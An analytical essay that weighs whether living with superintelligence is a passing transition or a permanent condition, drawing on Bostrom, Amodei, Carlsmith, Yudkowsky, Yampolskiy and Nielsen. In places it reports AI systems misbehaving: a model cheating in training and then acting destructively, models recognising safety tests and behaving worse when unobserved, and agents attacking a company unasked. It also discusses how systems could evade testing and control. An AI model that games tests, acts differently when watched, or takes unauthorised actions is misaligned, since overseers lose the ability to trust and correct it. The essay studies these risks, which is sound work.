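# Living with superintelligence indefinitely: is it a transition to get through or a permanent condition?

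## What "permanent" means when the subject is superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), writing about national security, describe it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an older definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts wisdom and social skill among the fields. Including these matters because a system could outdo every living mathematician and still fall short on judgement.

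Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what the relevant humans intend or would endorse. Who counts as relevant is disputed. Two governments can each want a safe system and build very different ones. Nielsen points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that what one person regards as safe is unlikely to be what Vladimir Putin regards as safe.

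People who expect someone to build superintelligence disagree about what comes afterwards. Some think civilisation will go through one dangerous period and then be safe, if it handles the first systems well. Others think people will have to manage the systems for as long as the systems exist.

No known system meets the definition as of December 2026, though AI is closing in fast on some kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon on METR's software tasks went from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) warns that the second figure is noisy, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's original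 chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities remain on an exponential path. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says a startup, Physical Superintelligence, used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008.

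Models still lag on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that an error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's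 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The date of superintelligence is therefore wide open, but the question about the centuries afterwards is the same whether it arrives in 2028 or 2060.

### State risk and transition risk

Researchers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe) sort dangers by how they depend on time. A state risk comes from being in a particular state, so the total risk grows with the time spent there. Someone who sleeps above a leaky gas boiler runs a small risk every night, and a tenant who stays ten years runs far more risk than one who stays a month. A transition risk, which some writers call a step risk, comes from moving into a new state and ends when the move is complete.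 For example, a patient having an inflamed appendix removed may die during surgery, but no longer faces the risk of the operation after healing.

Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk at the scale of civilisation. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the EA Forum's online reference work on effective altruism, notes that unless people learn to deflect them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Delay adds to the total risk, so there is always a reason to reduce a state risk soon. Anders Sandberg reached the same conclusion in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017), where he drew survival curves for humanity as actuaries do for individuals. There is no such general advice for transition risks, because waiting may or may not give people time to prepare, depending on the case.

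The distinction is usually credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though a few mentions are slightly older. Bostrom placed AI mainly among the transition risks, and much of his strategy depends on that. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. If waiting carries little risk and the transition is dangerous, it is better to arrive late and well prepared.

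The same notes include an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who doubts that waiting is low-risk. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have found no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them. Some step between a bare star and a star-faring civilisation must therefore stop almost everyone, and people call this step the Great Filter. A runaway AI that colonised space would be as visible as its makers would have been, so it cannot explain why astronomers see nothing. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, it is more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that strikes before AI arrives. The argument has gaps, because the filter may lie in the past, for instance at the origin of life. One commenter on the notes also observed that an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving the planet.

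Neither Bostrom nor Amodei disputes in this exchange that the step has an end. But calling a danger a transition risk already assumes that a safe state follows the transition. The EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. It suggests that most existential risk lies in transitions, because most of it comes from human activity and human-made risks tend to be step risks. But human-made risks can also persist, as nuclear weapons have posed a danger every year since people made them. Nielsen sees the nuclear build-up from the 1940s to the 1980s as a narrow escape, and adds that it is still early days.

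AI could also be both kinds of risk at once. A kidney transplant may be a better comparison than an appendix. The patient has to survive the operation and then take anti-rejection drugs, which increase the risk of infection for as long as the organ lasts. There could also be more than one transition. Bostrom considered a world that builds emulations of human brains first and AI later, and so faces a second transition after surviving the first. If each generation of AI designs a stronger successor, there may be many more transitions, and a long enough series of them is hard to distinguish from a continuing state.

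### Do the systems, the danger or the human losses remain?

Someone who asks whether superintelligence is permanent might be asking whether the systems will always exist, whether they will always be dangerous, or whether what humans lose by living with them is lost for good. That loss could be disempowerment or dependence. Disempowerment is when humans lose the ability to decide the course of events, whether or not they live well. Dependence is when they rely on AI so heavily that doing without it would be very harmful or impossible. Most city-dwellers depend on mains electricity but aren't disempowered by it, because their governments still decide how to run the grid. The reverse is also possible, since a country under foreign occupation may feed itself but have no say in its own affairs.

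Suppose a superintelligent system is thoroughly benevolent. It prevents wars and pandemics and stops anyone from building a hostile rival, so the danger is over, perhaps for good. But it also makes every important decision, and no group of humans could overrule it. Someone who counts only catastrophes would call this a completed transition, while someone who cares about self-government would call the same world a permanent defeat. MacAskill (2025) argues more generally in *Better Futures* that a future that avoids catastrophes could still fall far short of what is possible.

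Superintelligent systems would still be dangerous if humans kept power and the systems did exactly what their owners told them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, and that arguments about "rogue" systems distract from it. There may be an easy recipe for ending humanity that people don't yet know enough to find. If so, an obedient superintelligence could supply it to whoever asked. Perfect alignment with the user would not reduce this danger, and would arguably increase it.

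The danger could even outlast the systems. If governments agreed to dismantle every superintelligent system and succeeded, the knowledge of how to build one would survive in papers and in people's heads, and the cost of using it would fall. GPT-3, an early language model, took a large team and a lot of money to build, but Nielsen notes that within a few years small open-source groups were getting better results on modest budgets. Somebody would have to enforce a ban on superintelligent systems for as long as anyone could rebuild them.

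Dependence can outlast the systems too. If hospitals and power stations have run on AI for two generations, and the last people who knew how to run them by hand have died, people will still need the systems after they are switched off. Knowing that the systems are gone or safe is therefore not enough to tell whether the transition is over.

### What turns on the answer

If AI is a transition, the sensible plan is a concentrated effort. Governments and laboratories would spend heavily on the first systems and make sacrifices that nobody could sustain forever, because they would be temporary. A government might also take emergency measures, such as halting the training of larger models or putting inspectors inside every laboratory, on the understanding that these would end once the transition was over.

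A permanent condition is more like living behind a sea dike, which always needs maintenance. Engineers inspect it every year, and taxpayers fund the work even through decades without a great storm. The equivalents for AI would be maintaining oversight, choosing arrangements that people can reverse if they turn out badly, and keeping human skills in use so that people are still able to reverse them.

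A safety measure can look reasonable if living with superintelligence is a transition and alarming if it is permanent. Nielsen argues that for alignment to protect humanity, it must hold for all superintelligent systems, ever, and that seems to require all-seeing surveillance. He calls this path fraught and suggests a gentler version in which people and institutions watch one another, so that citizens also watch governments and companies. Many people might tolerate such a regime for ten years but object to it as a permanent part of life, so anyone who defends it as temporary should explain when it would end.

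That worry has a history in the field. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers think about existential risk, says one tenet of the dominant approach is that there is an overwhelming moral obligation to avoid existential catastrophe, "including through exceptional actions". Such an obligation gives little guidance on when those actions should end. If the danger is permanent, the case for emergency powers is too, and "emergency" no longer means something temporary.

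Temporary advantages can also become permanent. *How to make the future better* describes how a country or company with a passing technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system. This might give it a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow every rival without using force. The essay suggests that it might be wise to delay large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. This is a problem for the transition plan, because concentrating effort behind one leading project is likely to produce that kind of lead.

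A civilisation that treats a permanent condition as a transition relaxes just as the long-term work of upkeep begins. One that treats a transition as permanent pays for inspectors and drills it does not need, and may delay real benefits; Nielsen expects superintelligence to bring medical advances on the scale of the polio vaccine or larger. The second mistake looks easier to correct, because a government can close an idle inspectorate in a year, whereas a lost skill may take decades to rebuild. But if a careless rival is close to building an unsafe system, the second mistake is also dangerous, because it takes effort away from surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and upkeep is useless to a civilisation that does not survive it.

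### What different kinds of evidence can settle

In the transition view, the destination is existential security, a condition in which total risk over all future time stays low. Argument alone can identify what would have to be true for humanity to reach it, for instance that the first aligned system could and would stop anyone from building an unaligned one, but it cannot establish whether such a system is coming. The yearly risk would also have to keep falling, because even a tiny risk builds towards near-certainty if it never falls. A modeller can calculate how fast it must fall, but has to assume the starting figure. Models that treat humans and AI as two interacting populations are similarly limited, because they derive outcomes from assumptions about an AI population that nobody has yet observed.

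Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of civilisation. Examples would be a world dictatorship that could not fall and a good constitution that nobody could repeal. The opposite tendency is value drift, a gradual change in the aims of a person, an institution or an AI system. Feasibility studies of lasting institutions bear on both because they examine whether technology could hold a set of aims steady for a very long time. A positive finding would show that permanence is possible, but not whether anyone will choose it or choose well. Nobody has tried the proposed long-run arrangements between humans and superintelligent systems, so readers can check them for contradictions and hidden drawbacks but can't judge them by past results.

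Researchers can directly observe only the AI now in use. They can measure whether people who rely on it lose skills, and whether people who try to rely on it less succeed. Such findings are highly relevant to dependence and somewhat relevant to disempowerment. They are much less informative about the danger from superintelligence, because the systems studied fall well short of it.

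## The argument that the danger ends once the transition is made

People who expect the danger to end usually put their hope in the first safe system. If a superintelligence does what its makers want, they can set it to work on the next one, and on pandemics and war too, so everything after the first arrival gets easier. Different writers supply different parts of this argument. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

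1. The first superintelligent systems are the hardest to make safe, because people have to do it without superintelligent help.
2. If the first systems are safe, people can use them to make later systems safe.
3. People can also use them to reduce other existential risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.
4. So the total danger falls to a very low level.
5. It stays there.

Anyone who accepts the whole list believes in a "time of perils", a short period of high existential risk followed by very low risk. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this hypothesis. The last item on the list matters because a danger can fall a long way and then rise again.

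In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence would reduce other risks, such as weapons built by advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first might deal with the dangers of nanotechnology for them. He thought humanity would probably have to take the risk of developing superintelligence one day anyway.

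Bostrom still writes as if there were one gamble. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes him as saying that a transition that goes well would help to safeguard the long-term survival of intelligent life from Earth. But his main conclusion, that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, doesn't need safety to last forever. He works it out from the point of view of people who already exist, so the operation only has to hold for their lifetimes. (If superintelligent medicine made those lifetimes very long, the question of permanence would come back.)

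On this argument, the first superintelligent systems would be the hard case for three reasons. Humans would have to check them without help from an earlier superintelligence. Humans would also be checking something far more capable than themselves, whereas a superintelligence checking its successor might be only a little behind it. Finally, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks hidden faults from training are especially likely to surface when AI passes from weaker than humans to stronger, because the range of things it can do, including deceiving people, suddenly expands (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026).

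However, the first superintelligent systems will also be the weakest. They may be easier to contain than later ones, and mistakes with them may be easier to recover from. They are the hardest to handle only relative to the help available, and the rest of the argument depends on that help growing at least as fast as the difficulty.

### The image of growing up

Amodei's essay begins with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei calls the present a "rite of passage" and hopes for a civilisation that has "made it through to adulthood". Near the end he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, and calls learning to make machines that think "the hardest and final challenge".

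A rite of passage is over once the ceremony is done, and adolescence ends because bodies stop growing, but nobody knows of a comparable limit that AI will soon reach. Amodei himself wrote in January that AI might be only a year or two from building its next generation without human help. By the autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thought this process had begun across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

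The argument also depends on whether the species or the technology is the adolescent. The essay's title refers to the adolescence of technology, but most of the text is about the maturity of the species. If the species is the adolescent, the danger could end while the technology kept improving, so long as people and institutions became wise enough to handle whatever came next. Otherwise, the danger ends only when the technology stabilizes. In either case, a teenager grows up among adults who know roughly what adulthood is like, but humanity has nobody to ask. The astronomer's question is a good one because the aliens in the film have survived.

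The details of the essay fit the image less well than its opening and ending do. Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million of them, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He then lists five worries. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own, terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, a dictator or a company might use them to seize power, they might wreck the economy by competing in it, and the rapid change might have unforeseen indirect effects.

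Some of these dangers could plausibly be over after a generation. Economies have absorbed new technology before, and a power struggle can be settled. Mass killing is different, and Amodei in effect treats it as a state risk. He worries that AI will give a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist, and that if many such people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The risk ends only if defences become good enough and stay that way.

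His case against stopping AI creates a similar problem. He thinks a halt is untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't follow it, others will. But the recipe will still be simple after the first systems have turned out well, so somebody could follow it carelessly in 2090.

Amodei answers that good AI will be among the best defences against bad AI. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but that with the right choices people can make them very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and the complaint seems fair. Even if the claim is true, "very small" could mean the risk in a given year or the risk for all time. In his January essay, Amodei is more guarded. He hopes that people can use trustworthy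 AI to anticipate and prevent later problems, but adds that this is "not guaranteed".

He also takes comfort in humanity's habit of finding the strength it needs at the last minute. A commenter in *on the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, compared this strategy to Inspector Clouseau's. The strategy is much more reasonable if people will need only one last-minute rescue.

### How much does a solution have to cover?

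Amodei writes about society's whole transition. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a narrower question, and his answer deliberately leaves out permanence.

Carlsmith defines failing on alignment as losing control, meaning that AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers end up dominating the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. People solve alignment, in his terms, if they avoid this, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, have built superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to do their best work. They have "avoided" the problem if they never build such agents, and "handled" it if they build them but can safely use them only for some tasks, such as mathematics.

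Carlsmith's standard for solving alignment is low in some respects. Access to the benefits means only that some humans could use them, and Carlsmith accepts that those humans might be a totalitarian regime. Voluntarily handing power to AI doesn't count as losing control, so a society could solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense and still end up disempowered.

Carlsmith then considers stricter definitions, such as "safety at all scales", which would mean being able to progress safely from the first, barely superintelligent agents to the most powerful agents any science could produce. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for humans to try to work through all of that now. There is no reason to assume that one set of techniques must work at every level, and it is sensible to approach the higher levels with a lot of help from safe systems at the lower ones.

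"Fully competitive safety" would mean being able to develop AI safely up to the highest level of capability while also keeping up with rivals who take no precautions. Precautions take time and money, a burden researchers call the alignment tax, and developers would have to cut it to almost nothing to meet this standard. Carlsmith asks only that the tax be low enough to keep anyone from losing control, given the rivals who actually exist. Most rivals don't want to lose control either, so a careful developer can warn them or share its safety methods with them. A few might want the most powerful system possible whatever its values, but Carlsmith notes that the system they built might care about its own successor's values and so be more cautious than its makers.

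"Permanent safety" would mean that civilisation was secure from loss of control forever, either because people knew how to keep scaling safely or because nobody was scaling. Carlsmith concedes that it sounds odd to say you solved a problem and then failed on it later, but says that demanding permanent safety seems like trying to "grip too hard" and control the future too much.

Meeting the definition doesn't even guarantee safety for the next few decades. One developer could have a safe superintelligence while a rogue system was already loose, or while reckless rivals held most of the world's computing power. Carlsmith doesn't require the situation to be stabilised, partly to keep the question technical and partly because some ways of stabilising it, such as strong central control, are frightening in themselves.

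Carlsmith says that a solution to alignment would bring "transition benefits", not that it would end the danger. Safe superintelligent systems could help design the next generation, deal with careless developers, improve cooperation between governments, and think through hard ethical questions. This claim is more modest than the numbered argument and easier to defend. Anyone who argues that solving alignment ends the danger needs a further claim, which Carlsmith deliberately left out.

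### A first system that can replace itself

Carlsmith also does not require "complete alignment", where AI systems fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. The classic proposal of that kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written in 2004 by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It tries to describe what a first superintelligence should do if its programmers didn't trust themselves to choose humanity's future.

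The idea starts with an example. A man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him, because he wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI apply the same reasoning to everyone. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agreed, and be much more willing to prevent something than to impose it.

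But Yudkowsky meant this as a starting process, which he called an initial dynamic, rather than a permanent government. Its main job was to find out what humanity would want in its place. That might be a different superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution. If people wouldn't want anything of the kind, the system would shut itself down. The programmers would not have to get everything right, as long as they made the system good enough at finding out what people would want.

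Yudkowsky therefore tried to keep irreversible choices out of the starting process. When someone suggested giving each person their own wish, with no collective decision, he objected that the programmers would then permanently fix the rules for how individuals affect one another. Humanity could move from a collective process to an individual one, but not back. He also expected ordinary voting to take over as people became wise enough for their votes to match what they really wanted. When a reader asked why humanity shouldn't grow up on its own, he answered that he would have the process run "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up".

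That is almost the reverse of Amodei's picture, in which humanity has to show maturity to get through the arrival of powerful AI. In Yudkowsky's, the AI arrives first and protects people while they mature.

A temporary process can still have permanent effects. Yudkowsky guessed that the replacement would include a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". He also thought that different starting processes might settle into different end points, each satisfactory by its own standards. Before launch, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but they would eventually have to give up control, and any safety after that would come from the process itself.

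The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists other problems with the proposal, including the extreme difficulty of building such a thing and the possibility that human values would not converge. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay itself that part of it was already obsolete, because he had confused a process for choosing a future with a pleasant future to live in. He and Nate Soares now argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is still useful for showing that a first superintelligence could, in principle, be a temporary stage rather than a permanent ruler, but it does much less to show that anyone could build one like that.

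It also requires a system that rewrites itself to keep its purpose through every rewrite. Otherwise, the process people launched will not be the one that eventually answers them. In 2004 Yudkowsky described preserving that purpose as relatively straightforward in theory. The transition argument has a similar requirement.

### Does one success carry over?

Suppose a laboratory builds a superintelligent system that is safe. Whether that makes the next system safe depends on why people were worried about superintelligence.

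People may have been worried because they didn't know whether their method worked. If so, most of the danger is at the beginning, because each success is evidence that the method will also work for later systems built the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that the method is sound and always works, and that otherwise it fails half the time. One success raises the chance that it is sound from a half to two thirds, and five in a row raise it to 97 per cent.

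The other possibility is that each new system brings new chances to make a mistake. If every handover from one generation of systems to the next had a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, regardless of earlier successes, humanity would have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through fifty handovers and about a 13 per cent chance of getting through two hundred. The real situation is presumably a mixture of the two possibilities, and the disagreement is largely about the proportions.

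Experience with current AI gives some support to the fresh-mistakes view. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, apparently because it had come to see itself as a bad person. Amodei reports that Anthropic solved this by instead inviting Claude to cheat and explaining that this would help staff understand the training tasks. It's encouraging that such a small change worked, but it also means that a small change in how a developer trains the next system could produce a new fault. Amodei suspects there are a vast number of these traps.

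An apparent success may also be incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. A more capable system could pass every test by behaving well whenever it suspected one. People would then ask it to help build its successor, and the problem would pass to the next system.

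Alignment that is good enough for one system may not be good enough for a more powerful one. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and did little damage. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have been catastrophic. If he is right, alignment has to improve as systems become more powerful, because a fault that is a nuisance in one generation could be a disaster two generations later.

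Carlsmith sees that the first systems don't have to share human values perfectly, but they must want to help keep later systems safe and correctable. Researchers call this range of motivations a "basin of corrigibility", by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push. A system inside the basin with slightly wrong aims would still help people find and correct the error, so small faults would shrink from one generation to the next, whereas outside the basin they would grow.

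The transition argument is strong if the basin exists and is wide, because the chance of failure would then fall with each handover, perhaps fast enough to keep the total risk low. But nobody has shown that the basin is wide for superintelligent systems, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy denies that any method of control could keep working through every later version.

The argument so far covers only the successive systems of one careful laboratory, and other laboratories will build their own. Amodei points out that AI developers use broadly similar training methods, so their systems may fail in similar ways at the same time. The systems may also all be built on only a few base models. Both possibilities weaken the common suggestion that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as humans do. And if attack is easier than defence, a small number of bad systems could do great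 harm even if most systems were good. One project's success extends to the rest of the world only if others copy it or someone stops them from doing worse. Using AI to enforce a fixed set of rules on everyone might achieve that, but it risks locking in bad rules.

### Better help later

The best reply to these doubts is that people will have help with the later problems. Today's researchers have to align the first superintelligence using their own minds and whatever weaker AI they have, but the people who align the fifth will have help from four generations of safe superintelligence, which will probably do nearly all the work. Carlsmith adds that if those systems try their hardest and still can't find a way to go further safely, humans working now would not have found one either.

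This is hard to fault as advice about where to put effort. Researchers in 2026 may have to deal with the first system soon, and it would be strange to neglect it for problems that much better minds will be able to study later. The argument is also a reply to the view that a solution is worthless unless it is guaranteed to last forever, since a doctor who gets a patient through the night has done something useful even if the patient will need other doctors.

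The reply is weaker as a reason to believe that the danger stays low. Later problem-solvers could have far better help than earlier ones and still fail, because the difficulty of their problem may grow more than the quality of their help. They also need time to use that help. If each generation of AI builds the next within weeks, the safe systems may not finish checking one successor before another is ready. This is part of the case for the speed limits on AI-driven AI development that Amodei proposed in November. Reckless developers could also have superintelligent help if they stole it or built it themselves.

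Carlsmith allows that the safe systems might report that they can't make a stronger successor safe. People could then stop building stronger AI and live with what they had, which might already be enough to cure most diseases. But everyone would have to stop, including people who didn't believe the report or thought they could do better. That would take the same open-ended enforcement as a ban on superintelligence.

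## The argument that the danger never ends

Most people who think the danger is permanent accept that safe early systems would help a great deal, but they doubt that the danger would stay low afterwards. The systems may never stop changing. Even obedient systems may put terrible weapons within anyone's reach. Good values may lose a long competition with worse ones, or there may be no decisive moment after which people could relax. These arguments are largely independent, so refuting one usually doesn't refute the others.

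### Systems that keep rewriting themselves

Yampolskiy compares lasting control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Ordinary software stays as its programmers left it, but a superintelligent system would keep learning and rewriting its own code. The online essay *Designing for perpetual control* opens with a 2024 remark in which he complains that people are promising a "perpetual safety device" that makes each new version as safe as the last. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* begins with him saying that he sees no good long-term outcome for humanity if people create general superintelligences.

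*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses a group of language models to break interviews from that podcast into premises. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs at the start and none for a hundred years or more. The argument relies on an unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Mathematical checking can approach certainty but never reach it, especially when the system changes itself. The system could also store parts of its code elsewhere in the world, so a guarantee about the code inspectors see would not cover all of it. People can recover from a failure of computer security, but not from extinction.

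*Designing for perpetual control* describes a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world and can run without help. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change and still keep running are safe for humans. If so, it will eventually change in an unsafe way. A perpetual motion machine fails because it loses energy and stops, whereas the learning machine would keep running but gradually stop doing what its makers intended. Engineers could build in mechanisms to correct it, but the paper argues that evolutionary pressures would defeat them.

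The comparison with physics is weaker than it sounds. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law makes a learning system drift towards killing people. The essay also introduces its main premise, that safe paths are rare, with a "what if". A system that wandered at random among its possible states would eventually reach a bad one, but a system that notices and corrects its errors isn't wandering at random. One commenter points out that humanity also keeps learning and changing without end, so the same logic applies to people left to themselves. The commenter thinks humanity may well destroy itself too.

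The theory of computation comes closer to a real impossibility result. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each one. They prove that no such gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement, and reject every other change. Their proof needs only a simple score, which is 1 if a program finishes with the output 1 and 0 otherwise.

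Suppose such a gate exists, and the current program scores 0. Someone can then write a new program that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the gate predicts. A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts the new program, the program outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the program outputs 1 and is a real improvement. The gate is wrong either way, so no perfect gate is possible. This remains true even if the gate may flip coins and be wrong up to a third of the time.

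Real gates consider only a limited number of candidates and run each for a limited time. Moser and colleagues show that an exhaustive check then works, but only for the score measured within those limits. They construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. If a laboratory tested every new version for a week, each version might behave slightly better than the last during that week but slightly worse in the years after it.

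However, the theorem doesn't rule out a safe gate. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that accepts only changes proven to be improvements is just as safe and more useful, provided that people can state what they want precisely enough to prove anything about it. The problem is then largely about competition, because careful developers would turn down some good changes that careless rivals accept.

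A more general reply is that safety doesn't require perfection, only that the chance of disaster falls fast enough from one generation of systems to the next. Safe machines could help by checking their successors. Yampolskiy accepts part of this. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the view that a "probabilistically safe system" is the best we can expect, and in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) he says the most people can hope for is safer AI. But he thinks that isn't enough, because where extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety".

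That seems too strong. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is very different from an even chance, and people already live with a small chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact. Yampolskiy also needs to claim that the chance of failure won't keep falling, which doesn't follow from the impossibility of a guarantee. His complaint that researchers have never shown the control problem to be solvable, even in principle, is stronger. To his credit, he also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling the problem impossible is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of.

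Koçak and colleagues compare Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people can manage the danger. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much like a spam filter. But he describes all this as a game of cat and mouse and "not a one-time event", so he too expects a contest with no end. Koçak and colleagues say the two men agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from failures.

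### What an obedient system makes possible

Even obedient systems worry Nielsen. He imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. Such a cult has existed: Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Japanese police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, but Nielsen worries that superintelligence would make such groups far more competent.

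Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doesn't expect the refusals to hold everywhere. Armed forces and some open-source groups will want systems without those limits, and the techniques for building a safe system also help to build a dangerous one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of retraining made an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

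Nielsen traces the problem to a difference between two goals. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, because people can test their success with experiments. Withholding dangerous truths is much vaguer, since people have to agree on which truths are dangerous and they keep changing their minds. The same knowledge also often has both beneficial and dangerous uses. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine and computing possible, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons.

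Bostrom calls the possibility of an easy recipe for ending humanity the "vulnerable world hypothesis". One candidate is mirror bacteria, artificial organisms made from mirror images of the usual molecules, which some scientists think would evade the immune defences of many species. Another is a homemade nuclear weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, said there was a method so simple that he didn't want to describe it. If such a recipe exists, it is a fact about nature, and success with AI won't remove it. People with brain implants or genetically enhanced intelligence might find it too, so the danger Nielsen describes isn't limited to machines.

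Nielsen himself gives the main reply, which is that governments can control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic sequences and watch dangerous groups, and that superintelligence can help them do it. He adds that people have usually released new technology and dealt with the problems as they appeared, as they did with the ozone hole. In a postscript, he says that someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin, without foreseeing the rule of law or the separation of powers.

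He gives two answers. The first is that superintelligence may bring discoveries faster than institutions can respond, and experts can be badly surprised. For example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The second is that nothing guarantees that defending against a technology is as easy as attacking with it.

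The worry about speed applies mainly to the transition. If discoveries slow after a few decades, institutions may catch up. An advantage for attackers could last much longer, though it would vary from weapon to weapon. Taylor's remarks led at least two people to produce plausible bomb designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Unlike secrecy, guarding a scarce material remains useful after everybody has learned the design.

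Many of the scientists who were working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned it. Such voluntary restraint helps as long as only a few specialists could do the work, but it would help much less if superintelligence put the work within reach of millions of people. Nielsen therefore makes a strong case that people would always need defences. How dangerous life would be even with them depends on facts about physics and biology that nobody yet knows.

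### When better values are a handicap

Carlsmith deliberately left permanence out of his definition of solving alignment, but in a July 2025 talk he asked whether goodness can compete in the very long run. He set aside the technical problem by assuming that AI systems pursue whatever values people give them, at no extra cost.

Humans couldn't compete as workers in that world, but AI systems could work on behalf of human values, just as parents can protect their children by hiring a security guard, even if they aren't strong themselves. The remaining worry is that some values are a handicap even with the best possible workers serving them.

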